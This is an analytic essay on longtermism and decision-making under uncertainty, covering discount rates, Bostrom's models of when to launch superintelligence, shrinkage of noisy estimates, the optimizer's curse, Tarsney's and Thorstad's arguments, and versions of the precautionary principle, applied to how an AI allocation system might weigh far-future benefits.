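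Some philosophers hold that we have a weaker duty, or none, to provide benefits when the choice itself determines who will exist to receive them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this view would also remove most of the duty to limit climate change. Most of the damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy changes who is born. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks governments owe something to the people of 2150, but it doesn't show how much governments owe them.

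The claim is also narrower than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to money that a society or donor could spend on any cause, and to the choice of a career. They say far-future effects might also dominate decisions within a single area of policy, but that this is far from obvious. A system that allocates livers can't fund asteroid detection instead, and it has duties to the patients on its list. Its designers could accept strong longtermism and still leave far-future effects out of its scoring.

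### Why *Astronomical Waste* favours safety over speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

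Although these figures seem to call for developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay loses only a small part of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of its value, about as much as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that a one-point reduction in risk is worth more than 10 million years of delay. Nobody could realistically delay technology by more than several decades, so anyone who counts every future life equally should put safety first.

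That exchange rate requires a very long future. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year forever, its expected future would be about 1,000 years, and one percentage point would be worth only ten years of delay. Even with no extinction risk, a pure time preference of 0.5% a year would cut those ten years to about two if the population stayed constant.

Speed and safety may also conflict less than the argument assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress across all sectors can lower the total chance of catastrophe, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. Society then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and a richer society will give up more for safety. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for acceleration that itself creates risk. Because their result concerns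 progress in every sector, it doesn't show that speeding up one especially dangerous technology is safe.

### *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and people alive today

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, counting only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and ageing, and one that didn't might kill everyone. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

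The simplest version, the go/no-go model, allows only an immediate launch or none at all. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

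(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

In practice, people could wait while researchers made the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and he finds the delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. The table shows some of the results, calculated without discounting.

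| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

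The 31.4-year figure comes from the formula in the paper's appendix. The corresponding table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, apparently copied from the entry beside it.

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon finished. Bostrom's formula amounts to launching once the risk falls to

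(m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), ρ is the rate of pure time preference, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, this threshold is about 19%. At that level, waiting another year would lower the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but the living would lose about as much from ordinary deaths during the year.

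Discounting makes the model more cautious, at least when life after the launch is no better than life before it. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of 18. A successful launch therefore multiplies the value of the remaining years by less than 2 instead of by 35, and the break-even risk with no safety progress falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is much better, discounting makes the model less cautious, because delay postpones the improvement. The next table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

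| Pure time preference | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Some of the delays under discounting are much longer. With a 3% discount rate, an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of only 0.1% a year, the optimal delay in the model is 142 years. Nobody alive today is likely to be alive then, so for the people included in the model, the delay amounts to never launching.

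Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many. To allow for this, Bostrom raises the discounted total of QALYs to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so doubling the total multiplies its value by about 1.67. In the 3% row, with life twice as good, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6%.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, such a system would normally arrive in ten years, and launching it immediately would carry a 50% risk. If society could build it now, the best course in his model is to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch at a remaining risk of about 26%.

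### Counting different people

The two papers give opposite advice mainly because they count different people. Bostrom had already described this split in the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that someone who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, while someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age first. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. That can include some future people, but as Bostrom noted, any choice with large effects on the future changes who is born, so in practice few people count except those now alive.

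The same safety model gives different best delays depending on whose welfare counts. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and no discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years if only the living count, and the risk at launch is 19%. If all future people count, the best delay is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is 0.9%. This second result assumes that nearly all the value comes after the launch and that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Adding a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait by only two years for the living alone, but shortens it to about seven and a half years for all future people, because each year of delay then reduces the value of everything that follows by 3%.

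An AI system therefore needs a setting for who counts as well as a discount rate. If half of option B's benefits would go to people who haven't been born yet, a system that counted only the living would value B at 5,000 QALYs even without discounting. No discount rate can reproduce that exclusion, because a rate gives the same weight to everyone who benefits in a given year. Counting only the living would include a 60-year-old treated in 2076 but leave out a 20-year-old treated on the same day.

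*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) argues against every version of the person-affecting idea that, other things being equal, we may create happy people but need not. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that many such views still support some longtermist work. If a large population will exist whatever we do, improving those people's lives can matter even to someone who sees no loss in people never being born.

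### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that the model leaves out most of what living people want. Many care about future generations, and few would accept a large chance of everyone's death in return for a thousand years of life. Häggström would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and says the paper doesn't mention consent.

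Häggström is right that the model recommends an immediate launch even at a 95% risk, but in the basic model this happens only if safety work makes no progress and future years count in full. With a 3% discount rate and life equally good after launch, the model recommends never launching in the same case. The point about preferences is a stronger objection. Bostrom thinks people's concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents', but this leaves out people who simply don't want humanity to end.

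Even a small concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. In the case with a 9.4-year delay, if people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years to protect later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. They would lose so little because expected years fall fairly slowly as the delay extends past the optimum.

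Other critics object to how the model treats distribution. Bostrom notes that the catastrophe risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous. Bostrom replies that the go/no-go model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He thereby explains why the second bargain seems worse, but also concedes that expected life-years leave out something important.

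The assumption that everyone would share the longer lives matters too. If only a tenth of people received them and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk of death below about 77%. But the launch would expose the other nine-tenths to that risk without giving them any extra years.

Even if everyone shared the gains, people of different ages would want different launch dates. If risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, then under the formula someone with five years left should accept a risk of about 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

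People might also be able to live much longer without superintelligence. If medicine alone cut death rates to the same low level just as a capable system became available, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. The paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so its main results don't show how much the possibility should lengthen the wait.

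Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving room to disown the conclusions. The paper uses vivid language in favour of speed, but Bostrom says in it that he is not recommending any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He has told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. It may be one component of a mixed view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories have votes, and he thinks it is worth working out what each component implies. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the delays in the paper's tables can't serve as advice until someone decides how many votes the other groups get. If future people had even a modest share of the votes, the best launch date could be decades later.

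## The case for preferring well-evidenced estimates

A health authority could give future people full weight and still turn down option B, the medical research programme with a 1% chance of success, because the 1% is only a guess. On this view, a speculative benefit should count for less than its estimate suggests, whether it would arrive next year or in 500 years. A distant benefit supported by good evidence would keep its weight. The argument is statistical and does not depend on pure time preference or a dislike of ambiguity.

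### How shrinkage works

Shrinkage means pulling a noisy estimate toward what one expected beforehand, the more so the noisier it is. Suppose that before anyone studies a programme, its true value v follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. This is the prior. An analyst then produces an estimate x, which equals v plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation e. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible v by the probability of getting the estimate x if that v were the true one. The product is proportional to

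exp( −(v − m)²/2s² − (x − v)²/2e² )

Collecting the terms in v gives another normal curve, with mean

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which a smaller variance (the square of the standard deviation) earns a larger weight. It can also take this form:

m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²)

The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between estimate and prior that the analyst should believe.

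If the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.5 gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and shrinks to 2.6. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 gets a weight of about one in a million and shrinks to 1.001. After adjustment, the more precise estimate is higher, although the other was originally more than 300 times as large.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this formula in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply several rough guesses together and treat the product as an expected value because they consider it as likely to be too low as too high. He wrote that such a donor would have to let a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit if a wild guess implied that $1,000 of medical research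 saves two lives.

Some websites already adjust their ratings for the number of reviews. BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers by users' scores, in effect gave each beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Karnofsky argued that cutting a doubtful estimate by a fixed percentage, as many people would, is far too weak a correction when the claim is extravagant. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an action is claimed to be worth X, with an error that is also about X. Shrunk toward the prior, the estimate becomes X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and 0.001 when X is 1,000. A bigger claim with equally poor support is therefore worth less. Even a 99.99% cut would leave X/10,000, which grows without limit as X does.

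### How much depends on the prior

The formula also works on logarithms, which suits programmes whose values differ by factors of ten. Suppose programmes that cost as much as option B typically yield about 100 QALYs, with a standard deviation of half a factor of ten (about threefold either way), and errors in planners' estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. B's estimate of 10,000 QALYs is 100 times the typical value. The formula keeps a fifth of that gap on the logarithmic scale, which gives a median of about 250 QALYs. The expected value is higher, about 430 QALYs, because the distribution has a long upper tail.

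Discounted over 50 years, option B's shrunken estimate of 430 QALYs comes to about 76 at 3.5% and about 200 at 1.5%, compared with 100 for option A. B won easily at either rate before shrinkage, but once the authority allows for the poor estimate, the better option depends on the discount rate.

The result also depends on the tails of the prior, which describe how often extraordinary programmes occur. A normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 practically rules out a value of 1,000. Even a careful estimate of 1,000, with an error of only 100, would shrink to 1.1, which is absurd unless one is certain that no such programme exists. If instead one programme in 1,000 belongs to a much more varied group, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the careful estimate shrinks only to 990. A rough estimate of 1,000, with an error of 1,000, shrinks to about 1.45, which is still a tiny fraction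 of the claimed value but noticeably above the prior mean of 1.

Priors with heavier tails weaken Karnofsky's argument further. Under a power-law prior, an estimate that is probably right to within a factor of three keeps a roughly constant share of its value however large it is, so a bigger claim is still worth more. Toby Ord raised this problem in the comments on the GiveWell post. He accepted shrinkage but argued that the right prior for extravagant claims is neither normal nor log-normal. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had criticised a bad way of calculating expected value, not the aim of maximising it.

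Karnofsky conceded that a prior is hard to choose. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending, and nobody has good averages for any of them. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the choice matters. Suppose an estimate of $100 per life saved describes the best 5% of charities treating a parasitic disease. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of the group span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for about $260 if they span a factor of 10. Karnofsky preferred to state an intuition openly rather than trust a rough formula, but officials can't easily check an AI system's equivalent of an intuition.

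### The optimizer's curse

Unbiased estimates also mislead when someone chooses among them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero. The table gives the same calculation for larger numbers of equally good options.

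| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. The best option's difference averages zero, so the chosen option's difference averages zero or more.

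The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the highest estimate identifies the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The overestimates come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in the original paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

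In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimizer overestimates the result but isn't making bad decisions. That is true if the same prior applies to every option and every estimate is equally noisy, because shrinkage then lowers the high estimates without changing their order. It isn't true when some estimates are much noisier than others.

Consider 1,000 programmes whose true values average 100 QALYs, with a standard deviation of 20. Trials have measured half of them with an error of 10, and experts have guessed at the other half with an error of 100. A system that picks the highest raw estimate will nearly always choose a guessed programme, with an average estimate of about 410 QALYs but an average true value of only 112. A system that first shrinks each estimate toward 100, with more shrinkage for larger errors, will choose a measured programme,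 with an average raw estimate of 168 and an average true value of about 154.

An AI system is especially exposed to this overestimate because it can generate and score thousands of budgets overnight, while a committee might compare five proposals. The number of options alone raises the overestimate fairly slowly, as the table shows. The greater danger is that a wide search brings in options nobody has studied, which supply most of the extreme estimates. Applicants can also learn what the system rewards. Karnofsky warned that if donors relied on raw estimates, charities would have every incentive to announce that they worked on the highest-value programmes and to disclose nothing that might lower their estimates.

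Smith and Winkler propose ranking options by their shrunk values, which removes the curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from, and suggests instead setting a minimum acceptable value and picking the option that would still meet it despite the largest error in its estimate. With a minimum of 80 QALYs, the estimate for the measured programme above can be wrong by 8.8 times its error, and the guess by only 3.3 times. But if the minimum is 200, the measured programme's estimate already falls short and the method picks the guess, so the choice depends on a minimum that is also debatable. Avoiding formulas doesn't help either, because a funder who compares charities informally is still picking a winner from uncertain and possibly biased impressions, as Coverage Critic (2019) points out.

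### Cluelessness and the claim that effects wash out

Even a good trial measures only a small part of what a programme causes. Hilary Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across a road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the decision to stop.

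In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that an act's effects neither die away over time nor cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. As in a random walk, the typical size of a sum of independent good and bad effects grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total is on average about 80 effects away from zero. Nobody can therefore be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

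The expected value can still be clear. Helping the woman and walking on are equally likely to lead to the birth of a future tyrant, so that possibility doesn't affect the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Her reasoning treats possibilities as equally likely when the evidence doesn't favour either, a principle that can give contradictory probabilities. For example, a book of unknown colour has a one-half chance of being red if the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if each colour counts separately. Greaves argues that some restricted form of the principle is still reasonable. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than she believes.

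Complex cluelessness arises when there is evidence on both sides and no agreed way to weigh it. A vaccination programme saves children, and may also change population growth, incomes and emissions for generations. Analysts know something about each effect, so they can't assume the effects cancel out, but they may have no idea what the total is.

This problem is no reason to prefer well-measured programmes, because Option A's patients will also have children, earn money and burn fuel. The trial behind A's 100 QALYs covers only the patients' health. An authority that penalises B for its unknown long-run effects while ignoring A's is applying a double standard.

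A stronger argument for preferring measured benefits is that nobody can predict the direction of long-run effects, so they average to zero in expectation. This is plausible for accidental effects, such as who meets whom, but much less plausible for an action that aims at one lasting result that most people agree is better, such as preventing extinction. For such actions, the important question is how long the result would last.

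### Tarsney's model

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health yields 10,000 QALYs, while using it to reduce existential risk slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, the point at which Tarsney considers the far future to begin.

The gain lasts only until an event makes it irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the spending saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another species might have built a civilisation anyway. If such events arrive at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The value of the spending is then

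p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the rise in the chance of survival, E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, S is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. Tarsney mostly chose parameter values unfavourable to longtermism.

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of surviving 1,000 years (p) | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Value on Earth (E) | 6 billion QALYs a year |
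| Value per settled star (S) | 300 million QALYs a year |
| Space settlement | begins in 1,000 years, at a tenth of the speed of light |
| Last date counted | 10^14 years, or 500 million years without settlement |
| Rate of disrupting events (r) | varied |

To get p, Tarsney assumed that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. The next table shows the value of the existential-risk spending as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

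| Yearly rate of disrupting events | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the existential-risk spending has the higher expected value if disrupting events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years (0.0135% a year). Its advantage grows steeply as those events become rarer, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. If people stay on Earth, the expected gain, p × E, is 0.00012 QALYs a year and would have to last about 83 million years on average to match 10,000 QALYs.

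The Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference is about 37 times the threshold for the space settlement case, so discounting at that rate would reverse the result even if nothing ever disrupted the gain.

The Earth-only case holds under other reasonable inputs. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually supports 100 times as much welfare as today, the existential-risk spending is the better option at any rate of disruption below about 0.6% a year.

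Tarsney then allowed for uncertainty about the inputs. If there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that people settle other stars, and then a 1-in-1,000 chance that disrupting events are as rare as one in a million years, the spending is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding small chances of faster settlement and of vast numbers of simulated minds around each star raises the multiple to about 160 billion, but nearly all of that comes from combinations of assumptions with a joint probability of a trillionth or less. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the most extravagant assumptions might have a probability as low as 10^−1000, which Tarsney thought overconfident.

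Karnofsky's argument and Tarsney's both apply the ordinary rules of probability, but doubt has opposite effects in them because their priors differ. Doubt about an estimate lowers its value in Karnofsky's formula, while doubt about the rate of disruption raises the value in Tarsney's model, because the cases with rare disruption dominate the average. Tarsney's model allows a heavy tail, here a small but fixed probability of an astronomically large effect, and Karnofsky's normal prior rules one out. Nobody has data on that tail, so neither calculation can disprove the other.

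Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal to longtermism, and that it may be wiser to plan for thousands or millions of years than for billions. Some long-term projects also do better than others in the model. The effects of a constitutional reform probably fade much faster than those of preventing extinction, because later governments can undo the reform, or adopt it themselves if the first attempt fails.

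### Thorstad's critique

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may sometimes decide what is best, but argues that they do so in far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. He gives three reasons. The probability of a long-run effect usually falls quickly as its size increases, which he calls rapid diminution. Effects that do persist may cancel each other out. And people may be unaware of their best long-term options or, as Riley Harris adds in a summary of the paper, fail to recognise them.

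Thorstad illustrates rapid diminution with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an effect larger than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomically large effects add almost nothing to the expected value. He doesn't claim that a normal distribution is always right, and a heavier tail would weaken this example just as it weakens Karnofsky's. Persistence scepticism, the view that most actions have no large effect on the distant future, supports his case better. That view seems right for most everyday decisions, so longtermists have to explain why a particular action would be different.

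Thorstad allows that NASA's asteroid survey may be an exception. The survey mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected strike would cause extinction. With 10^13 future lives at stake, he puts the cost at $7 per life. That figure seems to omit the chance of an impact. Including it gives about $42,000 per life, far more than good health charities need to save one. With 10^16 future lives, the cost falls to about $42, so even the survey's cost-effectiveness depends on the population estimate.

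In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of causes, AI safety had the highest estimated value and the weakest evidence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes a leading argument for the risk that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, but he argues that this doesn't show the system would go that far to get it, just as most people want money but few rob banks.

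Thorstad also reports that the language model GPT-4o, given the goal of curing cancer quickly, rejected his suggestion of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. An old model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable agent would act. His broader criticism of the power-seeking argument is stronger, but a gap in one argument for a risk doesn't make the risk small. Someone could reject that argument as it stands and still think Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% figure is reasonable.

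### The record of long-range forecasting

Studies of past forecasts generally find that accuracy falls as forecasts extend further into the future. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reported that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell toward chance about five years out, although Tarsney notes that accuracy stayed above chance. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing.

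The record of long-range forecasting is limited. In a 2019 survey, Luke Muehlhauser counted forecasts of more than ten years as long-term, and found that many were too vague to score or had no stated probability. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead, so calculations about the year 3000 extrapolate from a record of a few decades at most.

AI forecasters can't fill this gap soon. A model released in 2026 won't have a scored 20-year forecast until 2046. Researchers could test it on questions from 1990, but its training data probably describe what happened next, so a good score might reflect memory rather than forecasting skill.

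The evidence is a reason to trust distant estimates less on average, and engineers apply a similar idea when they shorten an agent's planning horizon because its model of the world is inaccurate. But accuracy depends on the subject as well as on how far ahead the prediction looks. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2076 far better than economists can predict whether there will be a recession next year.

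### Unmeasured benefits and the value of research

Longtermists can answer that a preference for good evidence easily turns into a bias against whatever is hard to measure. Shrinkage moves a doubtful estimate toward the prior, but leaving the benefit out sets it to zero, which is often a worse estimate than the doubtful one. If a trial followed patients for five years, a system that counted only trial results would count no benefit in year six, even though many patients would still be alive and well. Evidence is also unevenly distributed, because drug companies pay for trials of products they can sell, while few firms have a similar reason to study cleaner air. A system that funded only well-evidenced programmes would therefore favour what those companies chose to study.

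A cautious prior can do similar harm. A prior based on ordinary health programmes would have greatly lowered an early estimate of the value of smallpox eradication, which turned out to be one of the most valuable public health achievements ever.

Research can also turn a poor estimate into a good one. Suppose four teams each estimated B at 10,000 QALYs with the same tenfold error. Averaging their estimates would halve the error on the logarithmic scale, and B's middle value after shrinkage would rise from 250 QALYs to 1,000. This only works if the teams' errors are independent, and four runs of the same language model would probably share many errors.

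An authority can also use a shrunk estimate to work out how much a study is worth. With the same prior and a discount rate of 3.5%, B's expected value is about 76 QALYs, so an authority that must choose today should take A, which provides 100. But B has about a 22% chance of being the better option. If a study could reveal B's true value before the choice, the authority would get about 124 QALYs on average. The study is therefore worth up to 24 QALYs, almost a quarter of A's value.

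Karnofsky would probably welcome this use of his argument. He objected to taking estimates literally partly because nobody would then pay for a sceptical inquiry into an option that already looked far better than the rest. GiveWell chose to investigate, and its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that it found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid.

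Some estimates will stay poor no matter how much anyone spends on research. No study finished this decade can measure what a programme does in 2076, and nobody can run a trial on events that happen once in 10,000 years. A system's ranking of such benefits will depend mostly on the prior its designers chose.

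## The case for precaution

Some threats are so rare or so new that nobody has a reliable prior for them. Advocates of precaution respond by giving bad outcomes extra weight or by avoiding irreversible steps. Shrinkage lowers a poorly supported estimate whether it concerns a benefit or a harm. Advocates of precaution, by contrast, hold back when the evidence of a benefit is weak but may act on weak evidence of a serious harm.

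### Versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It leaves open how much they should spend.

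The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts a weaker version of the precautionary principle with the statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that people should take precautions even before science has established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. For example, a company would have to show, to some agreed standard, that its chemical was safe. If the public had to prove harm instead, the company would have a reason not to investigate.

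The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built his "core" principle on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often absurd. It favours an option worth 7 or 6 over one worth 15 or 5, even if the 15 is 99% likely. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers should use maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, would face an unacceptable outcome under the other options, and are considering realistic threats. Option B, the long-shot research programme, doesn't meet the second condition because a health authority would care a great deal about gaining a million QALYs, so Gardiner's principle gives no reason to reject it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and points to the variety of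 cautious practices in navigation.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a template for versions of the principle. Users specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, and take the precaution whenever the evidence for the harm meets the standard. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means that the version of the principle that calls for it must not also recommend against it, and that people should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test.

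The legal scholar Cass Sunstein limits precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harms. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes extra protection against worst cases when an outcome could be catastrophic. When a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, Sunstein says regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. One reason he gives for extra protection against catastrophes, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), is that politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future.

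### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of stronger versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that they forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, because every course carries some risk. For example, a regulator that had to prevent every possible harm could neither approve a new vaccine, because it might have an unknown side effect, nor refuse it, because that might expose people to an epidemic.

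The economist Alan Randall replies that this objection assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually balanced. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious threats. Under Steel's consistency test, a version fails if it forbids both approving and refusing the vaccine, as it does when the harm is "any possible death". If the harm is "more than 1,000 deaths, through a mechanism that scientists have observed", the epidemic may qualify while the imagined side effect doesn't. Steel would have regulators first specify the harm they want to avoid, then use the weakest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

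Precaution needs some standard of plausibility, because anyone can invent a catastrophe that might follow from any choice. The philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as a precedent or an analogy with a known hazard. He distinguishes this standard from a minimum probability, since people may be unable to estimate how likely a plausible threat is. The standard matters even more for a language model, which can write a coherent disaster story for every option on a list.

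The history of regulation suggests that even a precautionary principle weak enough to avoid paralysis isn't trivial. Critics say it is, since everyone already accepts that action doesn't require proof. But regulators long disregarded the dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Steel adds that even the weak version rules out ordinary cost-benefit analysis when reliable probabilities don't exist and using the analysis would lead to inaction.

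### How cautious rules choose

Suppose a ministry must approve or refuse a farm chemical. Approval would yield 100 QALYs now through cheaper food, but the chemical might contaminate drinking water in 50 years, causing a loss of 10,000 QALYs. Expert estimates of the chance of contamination range from 0.1% to 1.5%. The figures in the table are not discounted.

| Option | Water stays clean | Water contaminated | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 1.5% |
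|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 100 | −9,900 | 90 | −50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

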